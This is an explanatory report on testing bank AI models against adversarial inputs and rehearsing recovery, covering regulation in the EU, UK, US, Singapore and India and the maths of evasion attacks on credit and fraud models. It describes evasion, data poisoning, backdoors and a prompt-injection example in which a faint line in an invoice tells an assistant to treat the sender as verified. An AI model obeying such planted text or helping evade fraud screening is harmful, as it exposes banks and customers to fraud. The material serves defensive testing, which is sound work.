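# Testing Bank AI Models for Resilience: Adversarial Inputs and Recovery Exercises

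## What are these two kinds of test, and how can a bank's AI model fail?

A bank can use adversarial testing and recovery testing to check whether the artificial intelligence (AI) it depends on will hold up under attack or breakdown. In adversarial testing, a tester gives a model inputs designed to make it err, to learn whether a fraudster or dishonest applicant could do the same and how much effort it would take. In recovery testing, staff rehearse their response to a model failure. They find out whether the bank can keep serving customers without the model and how soon they can restore a sound one. Both belong in the bank's resilience testing programme, the planned set of tests it uses to check whether its technology can withstand and recover from disruption.

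A model is the mathematical part of an AI system, which also includes the data feeds, software and hardware that let the model serve a business process. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, makes a similar distinction. Its *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), non-binding guidance on technology risks from AI, treats the model as one software asset within a larger combination of hardware, software and infrastructure. The distinction matters for testing because a sound model will still give wrong answers if the feed that supplies customers' incomes breaks.

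### How widely banks use AI

More than 90% of large, supervised banks in the euro area use AI tools, and 85% use generative AI, which produces text or images. These figures come from the *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), which the supervisory arm of the European Central Bank (ECB) prepared for finance ministers in November. The overview lists fraud detection, credit assessment, document analysis and customer service among the uses. The European Banking Authority's *Special topic* on AI gives a similar list and adds the models banks use to calculate credit risk for regulatory purposes. Fewer banks use AI for supervisory reporting or for valuing property.

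British figures cover the whole financial sector. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to the summary in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the figure at 75%, but the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, so the eleven-point difference does not reliably measure growth. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported, and outside suppliers provided 39% of all systems and 53% of those that firms rated most material.

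Adoption rates like these don't distinguish a bank that uses AI to summarise memos from one that uses it to refuse loans. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) is more informative about the second kind of use, though it relies on what 13 selected banks chose to report about themselves. Their fraud models worked in real time and raised alerts for human investigators. Their credit models mostly supported a human decision, but some banks let the model decide small retail loans by itself. The banks also disagreed about what "human in the loop" means. For some, it meant only that a person would explain the decision to a customer who asked.

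### An invented bank and its three systems

Aldermoor is a hypothetical mid-sized bank with customers in the euro area and Britain. It uses a decision-tree model to screen card payments for fraud, a neural network to score loan applications, and a language-model assistant to answer customers' questions. Aldermoor built the first two itself and rents the model behind the assistant from an outside provider. The loan model is the least typical of the three. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at the same 13 banks, tree-based models dominated both credit scoring and fraud detection, while neural networks appeared mainly in fraud detection.

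A card payment reaches the fraud model as a record, a row of values such as the amount, the hour, the shop's country and the number of payments the card has made that day. A decision tree sends the record through a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the amount is above €300 or whether the card has paid this shop before. Every route through the checks ends in a score. In the simplest version, the score is the share of past payments on that route that were fraudulent, so if 12 out of 400 were fraudulent, the score is 0.03. Working systems usually combine many small trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The ECB workshop notes list this method, called gradient boosting, among the established techniques in fraud detection.

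The bank needs a threshold to turn the score into a decision. Suppose that holding a genuine payment costs Aldermoor €10 in staff time and goodwill, while letting a fraudulent one through costs €190. If the probability of fraud is p, holding the payment has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p) and releasing it has an expected cost of 190 × p. Holding is cheaper once p exceeds 10/200, or 0.05. The bank therefore releases a payment that scores 0.03 and holds one that scores 0.06 for an investigator. A fraudster can get the second payment through by lowering its score to 0.04, without making it look innocent.

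The loan model is instead a neural network, which consists of layers of small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The last unit outputs an estimated probability of default between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the estimates for past loans move closer to what the borrowers actually did. Aldermoor approves small loans automatically when the estimate is below 0.08 and declines them otherwise. A loan officer who can see the score decides the larger ones. The network's score usually changes gradually as an applicant's figures change, whereas a tree's score stays the same until a value crosses the threshold in one of its checks, and then jumps. Testers therefore search for weak spots differently in each model.

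The assistant uses a language model, which converts text into numbers, calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Since the pick usually involves some chance, the same question can produce two different answers. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) includes this among the properties that make AI failures hard to reproduce and investigate. Because the assistant doesn't produce a single score that can be compared with a threshold, Aldermoor's testers have to write down beforehand what would count as a bad answer.

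### Four ways to make a model err on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often only slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. For example, suppose Aldermoor's loan model puts an applicant at 0.09, just over the limit. The applicant changes the stated purpose of the loan from "debt consolidation" to "home improvement", applies again and gets 0.07. The applicant's ability to repay hasn't changed, so if the first estimate was right, the second application is an adversarial example.

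An evasion attack uses such inputs against a model already in service, without changing the model itself. A fraudster with stolen card numbers might make the amounts and timing of purchases more like those of ordinary cardholders until the payments score under 0.05 and no investigator sees them.

Poisoning attacks work earlier, by corrupting the training data, labels or reference documents so that the model later misbehaves. At Aldermoor, a payment is labelled "genuine" if the cardholder confirms it. If a ring of account holders made fraudulent payments and then confirmed them, the training data would contain fraud labelled "genuine", and the next version of the model would be more likely to let similar payments pass. BaFin also warns of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that enter a model unnoticed during training and appear only when an input contains a particular trigger. Singh and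 colleagues report that none of the 13 banks in the workshops let a model keep learning by itself after deployment. This limits poisoning because corrupted payment records can change the model only when staff retrain it, and staff can inspect the data before they do.

The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text placed in a language model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a customer might upload an invoice for a disputed payment that contains a line, too faint for a person to notice, instructing the assistant to treat the sender as already verified. This can work because the model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the contents of the invoice as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably separate commands from material it should only read.

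### What the attacker knows, can change and wants

Testers classify attacks by how much access to the model each one requires. In white-box testing, the tester has full knowledge of the model, including its trees or weights, while in black-box testing the tester has access only to its outputs. Black-box access also varies. A tester who sees the exact score after every attempt can tell whether a change helped, but a real loan applicant sees only "approved" or "declined" and may attract attention by applying many times in a week.

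White-box tests are the harsher of the two, and Aldermoor can run them on its fraud and loan models because it owns both. They give some idea of how badly the models could fail if an insider leaked them or an outsider built a close copy. With the rented assistant, the bank is itself an outsider because the provider keeps the weights. Many firms are in the same position. Lewis Silkin reports that in the UK survey, 77% relied on deep technical understanding of the AI they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems.

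A tester also has to state what the attacker can change. An applicant can choose the loan amount and the stated purpose but cannot change the repayment history held by a credit bureau, and a fraudster cannot make a six-day-old account ten years old. A feasible attack changes only what a real applicant or fraudster could change, and keeps the record valid. Without this condition, a test may make the loan model fail on an impossible applicant, such as a 31-year-old who has held the same job for 29 years. The result would be mathematically correct, but the bank would learn very little from it about its exposure.

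Attackers also differ in their aims. Someone with stolen cards wants fraudulent payments to pass. Someone who wants to hurt Aldermoor might prefer that the model hold honest payments for review, leaving thousands of customers waiting at the till. A model can resist one of these attacks and still be vulnerable to the other. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted. A rate of 20% could be alarming or trivial, depending on the attacker's knowledge, freedom and aim. Security specialists call a statement of all three a threat model, and without one nobody can compare two tests or judge whether a repair has worked.

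### Outage and silent degradation

Models also fail without an attacker, and the most familiar failure is an outage, when the system stops responding. Outages can have non-technical causes. In June 2026, a US export-control directive covering two advanced AI models led their provider to suspend access, abruptly cutting Europe off. One model came back weeks later, while access to the other remained limited to organisations the US administration had vetted, as ECB President Christine Lagarde recounted in a speech covered in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. If Aldermoor's assistant had run on either model, both the bank and its customers would have noticed within minutes.

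Silent degradation is harder to catch, because the model keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. Shelby gives the hypothetical example of a credit model at a firm that gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model scores every application promptly and every availability measure looks normal, but the scores become less accurate as the customers change. The example does not show how often this happens. Suppose Aldermoor begins lending to the self-employed and approves 1,000 small loans with an average estimated default risk of 4%. It should expect about 40 defaults. If 90 borrowers default, the model was badly wrong about this group from the start. Since loans take months to go bad, the bank may have approved thousands more before anyone compares the two figures.

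Monitoring uptime cannot reveal any of this. Shelby proposes checking whether incoming applications still resemble those the model was built on, comparing predicted risks with actual outcomes, and defining in advance how large a gap counts as a service failure. UK practice appears weaker here than before launch. Lewis Silkin note that firms reported approvals and reviews before deployment considerably more often than ongoing monitoring after it. An outside provider can cause the same problem by updating the model behind an assistant, which may change the answers while the connection keeps working. Successful evasion and poisoning also usually look like silent degradation, which is one reason a bank should plan for attacks and recovery together.

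### The vocabulary of recovery

The recovery time objective is the longest time a system may take to be restored. Aldermoor might allow 30 minutes for fraud screening, since card payments never stop, and one working day for loan scoring. It would know when an outage began, but may not know when silent degradation did. If the bank starts counting only when somebody notices the problem, a loan model could give bad scores for four months and still meet its one-day objective.

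The recovery point objective is the furthest back a bank may have to go to restore usable data or a usable model. For an ordinary database copied every night, that is about a day, so the bank loses at most a day's entries. Poisoning can extend that to months. If corrupted labels began to enter Aldermoor's fraud data in March and an analyst finds them in June, every copy made since the spring retraining, including last night's, is as bad as the live model. The last sound version dates from February. It has not been trained on the fraud patterns of the past few months, so staff must weigh a clean but dated model against a current one they cannot trust.

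While they decide, the service needs a fallback, which is a way to continue without the model. This may be a set of fixed rules, an older model or manual review. Fixed rules could hold every foreign payment above €500, but this would annoy many travellers. Manual review suits loans better, but only if there are enough staff for the volume. If Aldermoor receives 2,000 applications a day and has 15 officers who can each assess 20, they will clear 300 and the queue will grow by 1,700 daily. A documented fallback may not work at that volume, and many banks may not even have one documented. Few of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops had explicit fallback procedures for AI failures; they relied instead on the general controls they apply to all their models.

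## What do regulators require banks to test?

EU law requires a bank to test every year how it would keep operating if its technology failed, whether or not it has written down a fallback for its AI. Most of the binding rules on testing cover technology in general. They apply to a fraud model because it is software that a service depends on, but they rarely address how a model differs from a payment server. Tests designed for models, such as simulated evasion, appear mainly in guidance that banks are not legally required to follow.

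### The yearly tests under DORA

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks and 19 other kinds of financial firm, including insurers, payment companies and crowdfunding platforms, with exemptions for some small ones. Article 24 requires these firms to maintain a resilience testing programme, except for microenterprises, which are broadly firms with fewer than ten staff. The testers must be independent, though they may be employees. The firm must fix every weakness the testers find and confirm that the fixes worked.

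The programme must include "appropriate tests", at least once a year, of all systems that support a critical or important function. DORA defines such a function as one whose disruption would materially harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with financial law. At Aldermoor, card payments would almost certainly qualify, which would bring in the fraud model because every payment passes through it. Consumer lending probably would too. The assistant's status is less clear. Losing it for a day would be a nuisance if customers can phone instead, but if thousands of them rely on it to block stolen cards, the bank would struggle to call it unimportant.

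Article 25 lists suitable tests, including vulnerability scans, source-code reviews, performance tests, scenario-based tests, end-to-end tests and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. Adversarial examples are not on the list. Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, treats the list as a set of examples. Its *Digital operational resilience testing* says that no firm has to run every test, and that the depth and frequency of testing depend on the firm's size, complexity and risks.

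The articles don't settle whether Aldermoor could meet its yearly duty by scanning the server that runs the fraud model, without testing the model on doctored payments. No article names such a test, and the bank has some discretion over its methods. But Article 24 also requires firms to consider the specific risks they face, and the fraud model exists because people disguise fraudulent payments. A supervisor could reasonably conclude that a server scan alone was not an appropriate test. The stricter reading seems better for this model, although the looser one would not contradict the text.

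### Continuity plans, recovery objectives and exits

DORA's recovery duties are more explicit. Under Article 11(6), a firm must test its continuity plans and its response and recovery plans at least yearly for the systems that support all its functions. This includes Aldermoor's assistant, whether or not it is critical. The firm must also test after any substantive change to a system that supports a critical or important function. The test scenarios must include cyber-attacks and a switch to backup facilities. A retrained fraud model may run on the same servers as before and still produce different decisions on thousands of payments, so whether retraining counts as a substantive change is a matter of judgment.

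*Testing of the ICT business continuity plans* (Springlex, 2024) reproduces the detailed standard on these tests, which requires firms to assess whether they could keep their critical or important functions going. Article 15 of DORA requires such standards to cover more than outages, including scenarios in which the quality of a function deteriorates to an unacceptable level, the failure of a supplier and, where relevant, political risks in the supplier's country. A bank could therefore base an exercise on a loan model that still responds promptly but gives poor answers, or on a government order like the one that cut European users off from two advanced models in June 2026.

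DORA defines a technology incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. Poisoned training data fits this definition, but a loan model that gets worse because the bank's customers have changed does not obviously fit, since nobody has breached anything. Article 10 requires firms to test their detection mechanisms regularly, but a bank could meet that requirement with good intruder alarms even if none of its alarms detect bad credit scores.

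Article 12(6) requires a firm to set a recovery time objective and a recovery point objective for each function. The firm must consider how important the function is and how its loss would affect markets, and the objectives must ensure that agreed service levels are met even in extreme scenarios. DORA does not specify a number of hours, so Aldermoor chose its own figure of 30 minutes for fraud screening. Article 12(7) also requires a firm to check the integrity of its data during recovery. After a poisoning attack, that check would have to go back to the first corrupted labels.

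Banks must also plan how to leave a supplier. If an outside service supports a critical or important function, Article 28(8) requires an exit plan that the bank has "sufficiently tested" and reviews periodically, though it sets no interval. The plan must cover both a decline in the service's quality and its failure, and the bank must identify alternatives and work out how to move its data to them. Under Article 30, the contract must require the supplier to test its own contingency plans. For a rented language model, moving the data may be easier than adapting to a replacement model. Aldermoor's instructions and safety checks were tuned to one model, and another may respond to them differently.

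### Controlled attacks on live systems

The European Union requires selected firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, the most demanding tests it sets. Each is a controlled attack on a bank's live systems, modelled on real attackers and overseen by an authority. Supervisors choose the firms based on their importance to the financial system, their technology risks and how mature their defences are. Testing must take place at least every three years, though a supervisor can shorten or lengthen the interval. According to the FMA, the first window runs from January 2025 to January 2028.

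Each test covers several or all of the bank's critical or important functions. The bank proposes the scope and an authority validates it. The testers then imitate the methods of attackers that pose a genuine threat to that bank. Large banks under direct ECB supervision may use only external testers. If the test includes a supplier's systems, the bank must ensure that the supplier takes part. Several banks may test a shared supplier together if separate tests could harm its other customers. Afterward, the bank gives the authority a summary of the findings and a repair plan, and the authority certifies that the test followed the rules.

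Article 26 requires the bank to identify all the technologies that support a function in scope, including the fraud model if it supports one. What the testers do to the model depends on the threat intelligence they start from. If the known criminal groups steal passwords and encrypt servers, testers who imitate them faithfully may never touch a model's inputs. The interval between tests is also long for a model that changes often. If Aldermoor retrains its fraud model every quarter, a test every three years covers one version in twelve.

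### What BaFin suggests for AI

BaFin's guidance of 18 December 2025 applies DORA to AI in much more detail. The EU's AI Act describes an AI system as machine-based, and a machine consists of hardware and software, which DORA already governs at financial firms. The guidance therefore treats a model as software, so a bank has to list, protect, test and back up its models as it does its other programs.

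Some of BaFin's guidance is compulsory because it restates DORA or its technical standards. A bank must scale its tests to the importance of the business process and check source code for anomalies before the code goes live. It must do the same for software from suppliers and open-source projects, as far as it can obtain the code. BaFin points out that an ordinary program becomes an AI system as soon as a developer connects it to an outside model, and that the testers may not know this has happened.

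The tests aimed at AI itself are suggestions. Depending on how critical the system is, BaFin says, it can make sense for a bank to:

- simulate evasion and poisoning attacks
- run penetration tests that use AI-specific attacks, for example in coordination with the cloud provider
- stress the system with heavily shifted data or with overload
- involve the vendor in testing a bought-in system, and obtain evidence of the tests

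A stress test with shifted data can be simple. Suppose 10% of Aldermoor's past borrowers were self-employed. The loan model predicted that 4% of them would default, but 9% did. For everyone else, it correctly predicted 3%. Over the whole portfolio, it predicted 3.1% and the actual rate was 3.6%, a gap that is easy to dismiss. The tester then reweights the same records as if 40% of borrowers were self-employed. The predicted rate rises to 3.4% and the actual rate to 5.4%. The tester has found, without new data, that the model would become unreliable if the bank expanded into this market.

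On generative AI, BaFin is less sure of the method. A language model serves many purposes, so no single specification exists to test it against. A tester can examine the probabilities the model assigns to each fragment of text, or can ask it test questions and have a person or another model grade the answers. Either result may stop being valid when the provider changes the model without notice. (An appendix works through the case of an assistant for a firm's own staff.)

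BaFin considers it sensible to include AI systems in continuity plans according to their importance, with their own recovery time and recovery point objectives. Article 11(6) then requires banks to test those plans at least once a year. BaFin also recommends archiving every version of a model, backing up models and data sets, and keeping exported copies somewhere the cloud provider does not control.

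The guidance is non-binding and states that it defines no supervisory expectations. It does not cover threat-led penetration tests or consider a model's mathematics and data, including how a bank develops and validates them. BaFin adds that DORA protects data integrity but has no rules on other aspects of data quality, such as whether the data represents the customers a model will score. The guidance suggests that a bank might simulate an evasion attack, but it does not specify how many successful attacks would be too many. Aldermoor's trouble with self-employed borrowers involves no tampering, so it falls largely under other rules.

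### The AI Act and credit scoring

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to making adversarial testing a legal duty. It requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and developers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes.

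Article 15 does not specify how to test any of this. Article 9 requires developers to test a high-risk system before it enters service, against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. A bank would choose its own threshold, such as allowing no more than 5% of feasible attacks on its loan model to succeed.

The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores. It therefore covers AI used for Aldermoor's consumer loans, but not a model that scores only companies. The list also includes AI that prices life or health insurance for individuals or selects job applicants. The Act exempts AI that detects financial fraud, and its preamble also excludes models that calculate banks' capital requirements. A customer-service assistant is not high-risk merely because a bank runs it, but customers must be able to tell that they are talking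 to a machine.

Of Aldermoor's three systems, the fraud model has the most determined opponents, yet it is the one the Act explicitly exempts. The Act classifies systems by the harm they could do to people's rights and safety, not by their exposure to attack, and it treats a wrongly refused loan as a serious harm. The fraud model is still subject to DORA, which does not define the "appropriate tests" it requires.

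Article 15 applies mainly to the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Aldermoor built its loan model, so it is the provider. A bank that buys a scoring system depends on the vendor for compliance and mostly has to follow the instructions and supervise and monitor the system. None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Even then, they won't apply to a system already in service until its design changes significantly.

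### Britain: how much disruption is too much

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority require each bank to identify its important business services. These are services to outside users that, if disrupted, could cause intolerable harm to consumers or threaten the bank or the financial system. For each service, the bank sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it may allow, expressed as a length of time and any other useful measure. It must test regularly, and after material changes, whether it could stay within that tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within their tolerances.

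Suppose Aldermoor decides that British customers can tolerate at most four hours in which more than 5% of card payments fail. An attacker manipulates the fraud model into holding 8% of legitimate payments, and staff need six hours to replace it with fixed rules. The bank has breached its tolerance even though every server kept running. A tolerance based on failed payments can therefore reveal a misbehaving model that an uptime measure would miss. It works less well when the model lets fraud through, because payments still complete normally and the losses appear elsewhere.

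A separate PRA document, supervisory statement SS1/23, covers the quality of models and took effect in May 2024. It sets out five principles, which cover model identification and risk classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures for models that underperform. The statement is addressed to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and it states expectations rather than rules. It is not specific to AI, but Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI models. She also wrote that the PRA meant to build on the principles during 2026.

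Breeden's letter was a reply to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which had accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. The committee said the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority must conduct AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. Breeden rejected the accusation but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. She said the Bank was already analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets. It was also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of the sector, and working with other countries on simulations of AI trading agents that all move in the same direction. She did not promise a separate AI stress test in the letter.

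The committee and the Bank mostly discussed matters other than the robustness of individual models. A market stress test assesses whether banks could absorb the losses if AI-related shares collapsed or trading programs sold together. A bank could pass even if its fraud model were easy to evade. The AI scenarios in operational tests are more relevant to model robustness, and an industry group that the Bank co-chairs has published two cyber scenarios for firms to rehearse.

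The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would put their services to the financial sector under direct oversight. Breeden replied that the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had not yet designated any company. Until it designates them, a British bank that rents its AI assistant has to get most of its assurance through its contract with the supplier.

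### The United States: guidance with a gap for generative AI

For fifteen years, American banks based their model testing on a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The three agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

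The guidance describes testing as checking whether a model performs as intended. Developers might test the model on data they held back during training or data from a later period, or compare it with models built on other assumptions. Validation generally comes before first use. Afterwards, the bank compares the model's outputs with real outcomes and watches for changes in products, customers and markets. These checks are good at catching declines in performance that might otherwise go unnoticed. The Federal Reserve's list of testing methods does not mention deliberately altered inputs.

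A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions with little supervision) from the guidance because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers other AI models. If Aldermoor were American, the guidance would apply to its fraud and loan models, while its assistant would fall under the bank's general risk management. In a bulletin published with the new text, the OCC (2026) said that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including the two excluded kinds. The OCC also withdrew older documents, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

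In November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework that its examiners may use to evaluate generative and agentic systems. The OCC calls these systems "Super Intelligence", a term from an October executive order. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC describes resilience as a bank's ability to detect and contain a failure, recover from it, and keep critical processes running in the meantime.

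Examiners may look at whether a bank has tested its controls, can suspend an AI system and can reverse harmful actions, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. In *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), Greenberg Traurig expects closer attention to payment agents, real-time credit decisions and systems that release payments held for suspected fraud. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, but banks still have good reason to prepare for the questions examiners might ask.

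Other American rules are also becoming more permissive. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes a plan to replace the 2023 guidance on suppliers, which the agencies thought banks were applying too broadly. The new guidance would let a bank accept some remaining risk where alternatives are limited, as is often the case with advanced language models. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked how its technology examinations should assess incident response and AI threats without discouraging controlled experiments.

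### Singapore and India

Singapore, unlike DORA, sets a numeric limit on recovery time. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's binding Notice on Technology Risk Management requires banks to set a recovery time objective of no more than four hours for each critical system, meaning one whose failure would significantly disrupt the bank's operations or materially affect its service to customers. At least once every 12 months, a bank must validate and document how it tests recovery. The four hours run from the point of disruption, which suits an outage better than degradation that goes unnoticed.

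The authority has taken a less strict approach to AI. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. Firms would be expected to keep an inventory of their AI, assess the risk of each use, and apply controls proportionate to that risk, including testing before deployment, cybersecurity, and monitoring after deployment.

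India's proposals are the most direct on both adversarial testing and recovery exercises. In August 2025, a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India published its report on a framework for responsible and ethical AI, known as FREE-AI. It recommended that banks and other regulated firms test their AI systems by attacking them throughout the systems' life, more often and more thoroughly where the risk is higher, and again when threats change. It also recommended that continuity plans cover a decline in a model's performance as well as ordinary system failure, and that firms test their fallbacks in drills. These recommendations are not binding unless the central bank turns them into rules.

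| Source | Who | What to test | How often | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, Art. 24–25 | EU financial firms except microenterprises | Systems behind critical or important functions | At least yearly | Law |
| DORA, Art. 11(6) | EU financial firms, with exemptions | Continuity and recovery plans | At least yearly, and after substantive changes | Law |
| DORA, Art. 28(8) | Firms with suppliers behind critical or important functions | Exit plans | Periodic review; no fixed interval | Law |
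| DORA, Art. 26–27 | Firms that supervisors select | Live systems, by controlled attack | At least every three years, unless the supervisor changes it | Law |
| BaFin | German banks and insurers | AI systems, including by simulated evasion and poisoning | According to risk | Suggestion |
| AI Act, Art. 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk AI, including consumer credit scoring | Performance and robustness | Before service | Law, from December 2027 |
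| UK resilience rules | Banks and other larger firms | Ability to stay within impact tolerances | Regularly | Rules |
| SR 26-2 | Mainly US banks above $30 billion | Models other than generative and agentic AI | According to risk | Guidance |
| Singapore's technology notice | Banks | Recovery of critical systems | At least yearly | Rules |
| India's FREE-AI report | Regulated firms | AI systems under attack; fallbacks | According to risk | Recommendation |

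### What supervisors were asking in autumn 2026

By autumn, supervisors were mainly concerned with attackers who use AI. A criminal with an advanced model can find weaknesses in a bank's software faster, even if the bank itself uses no AI. On 7 July, the ECB's chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, gave euro-area banks until 31 October to submit plans against such threats. CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* reports that she wanted banks to fix vulnerabilities faster, better protect exposed systems and third-party software, and strengthen their arrangements for crisis management and recovery.

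The letter went to the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026). The ECB meant to review each plan and compare the plans across the sector to find common weaknesses. It planned no penalties and postponed its annual technology questionnaire from September to February 2027 to give banks time. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called the warning sensible on the same day but said the Bank's approach was "not about issuing edicts".

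In August, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities followed with a joint statement suggesting, among other things, that firms test their incident reporting and continuity processes against AI-assisted attacks and the failure of several systems at once. Linklaters (2026) notes that the statement creates no new obligations. Testing for simultaneous failures is also useful for a bank's own models. For example, Aldermoor's fallback for loan scoring is manual review, which will not help much if the same attack has locked the loan officers out of their files.

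American regulators' questions to banks about AI became more specific in October, according to six unnamed people who spoke to Reuters (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed models and whether they used AI agents in cyber defence. They also asked what limits applied to agents, who approved their actions, whether the bank could trace an agent's decisions afterwards, and how it would shut one down. The regulators were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

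European supervisors were asking more about recovery. In Britain, supervisors encouraged the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, which relies on systems entirely separate from the bank's main technology. It is expensive, and the authorities planned to work with the industry rather than impose it. Euro-area banks had to map where they and their suppliers used AI, identify important dependencies, and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Khaleej Times reports that significant gaps remained at some firms.

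These questions come from anonymous sources and may not reflect what every bank heard. The ECB's annual review gives a broader reason for the concern about recovery. It found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026). These figures cover all of the banks' technology, not AI models specifically. But restoring a model requires working systems and backups that nobody has tampered with, and many of these banks still had ordinary technology problems to fix.

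## How is a credit or fraud model tested with adversarial inputs?

BaFin suggests that banks simulate evasion attacks but leaves the method to them. In most research, a tester takes a record that the model handles correctly, such as a loan application it refuses, and searches for the smallest or cheapest change that reverses the decision. This is an optimisation problem, and the hard part is stating it so that the solution is a change that a real applicant or fraudster could make.

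### Stating the problem

Call the original record x, the change δ and the model's decision f. The tester wants the cheapest δ that meets these conditions:

- f(x + δ) differs from f(x), so the decision flips
- δ alters only fields that the attacker can change
- x + δ is still a valid record

Testers define the "cheapest" change in different ways. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measures a change by its largest movement in any single field. Other testers count the altered fields or estimate what the change would cost the attacker. To compare fields in different units, such as euros and years, the tester first standardises each field by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of €20,000, a movement of 0.3 on the standardised scale is €6,000.

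The tester can also set a limit on the size of the change and measure how much damage a change within that limit can do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define a set of allowed changes and look for the one that maximises the model's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer. A fixed limit suits routine testing because the bank can apply it to every new version of a model. The tester can also estimate the smallest change that works by raising and lowering the limit.

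### Why a bank record is not an image

Researchers developed many of these methods on photographs, where a tester can change any pixel slightly and still have a valid picture. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that read tables of data, and explains why changing the values in a table as freely often produces impossible records.

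Categories are the simplest case. A model usually stores the card type as a group of columns, with a 1 for the right type and 0 for the others. An attack designed for images might leave a card 0.6 Visa and 0.4 Mastercard. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repairs such a record by setting the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0.

Other fields must be consistent with one another. For a loan of amount L at a monthly interest rate r over t months, the instalment is L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1). A €10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months costs €332.14 a month. If an attack reduces the loan to €9,000, it must also reduce the instalment to €298.93, or the bank's software may reject the record before the model scores it. Zeng and colleagues recalculate the instalment after every step of the attack. They also check simpler rules, such as that an applicant's open credit accounts don't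 outnumber all the accounts on file.

Fraud models add another difficulty because many of their inputs are calculated from earlier payments, such as the number of payments made with a card in the past 24 hours or how far an amount is from the cardholder's average. Carminati, Santini and colleagues point out in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* that an attack on these features can produce a combination that no actual payment would generate. A tester who changes only the 24-hour count, from 5 to 12, has assumed seven extra payments, each of which would alter other features too.

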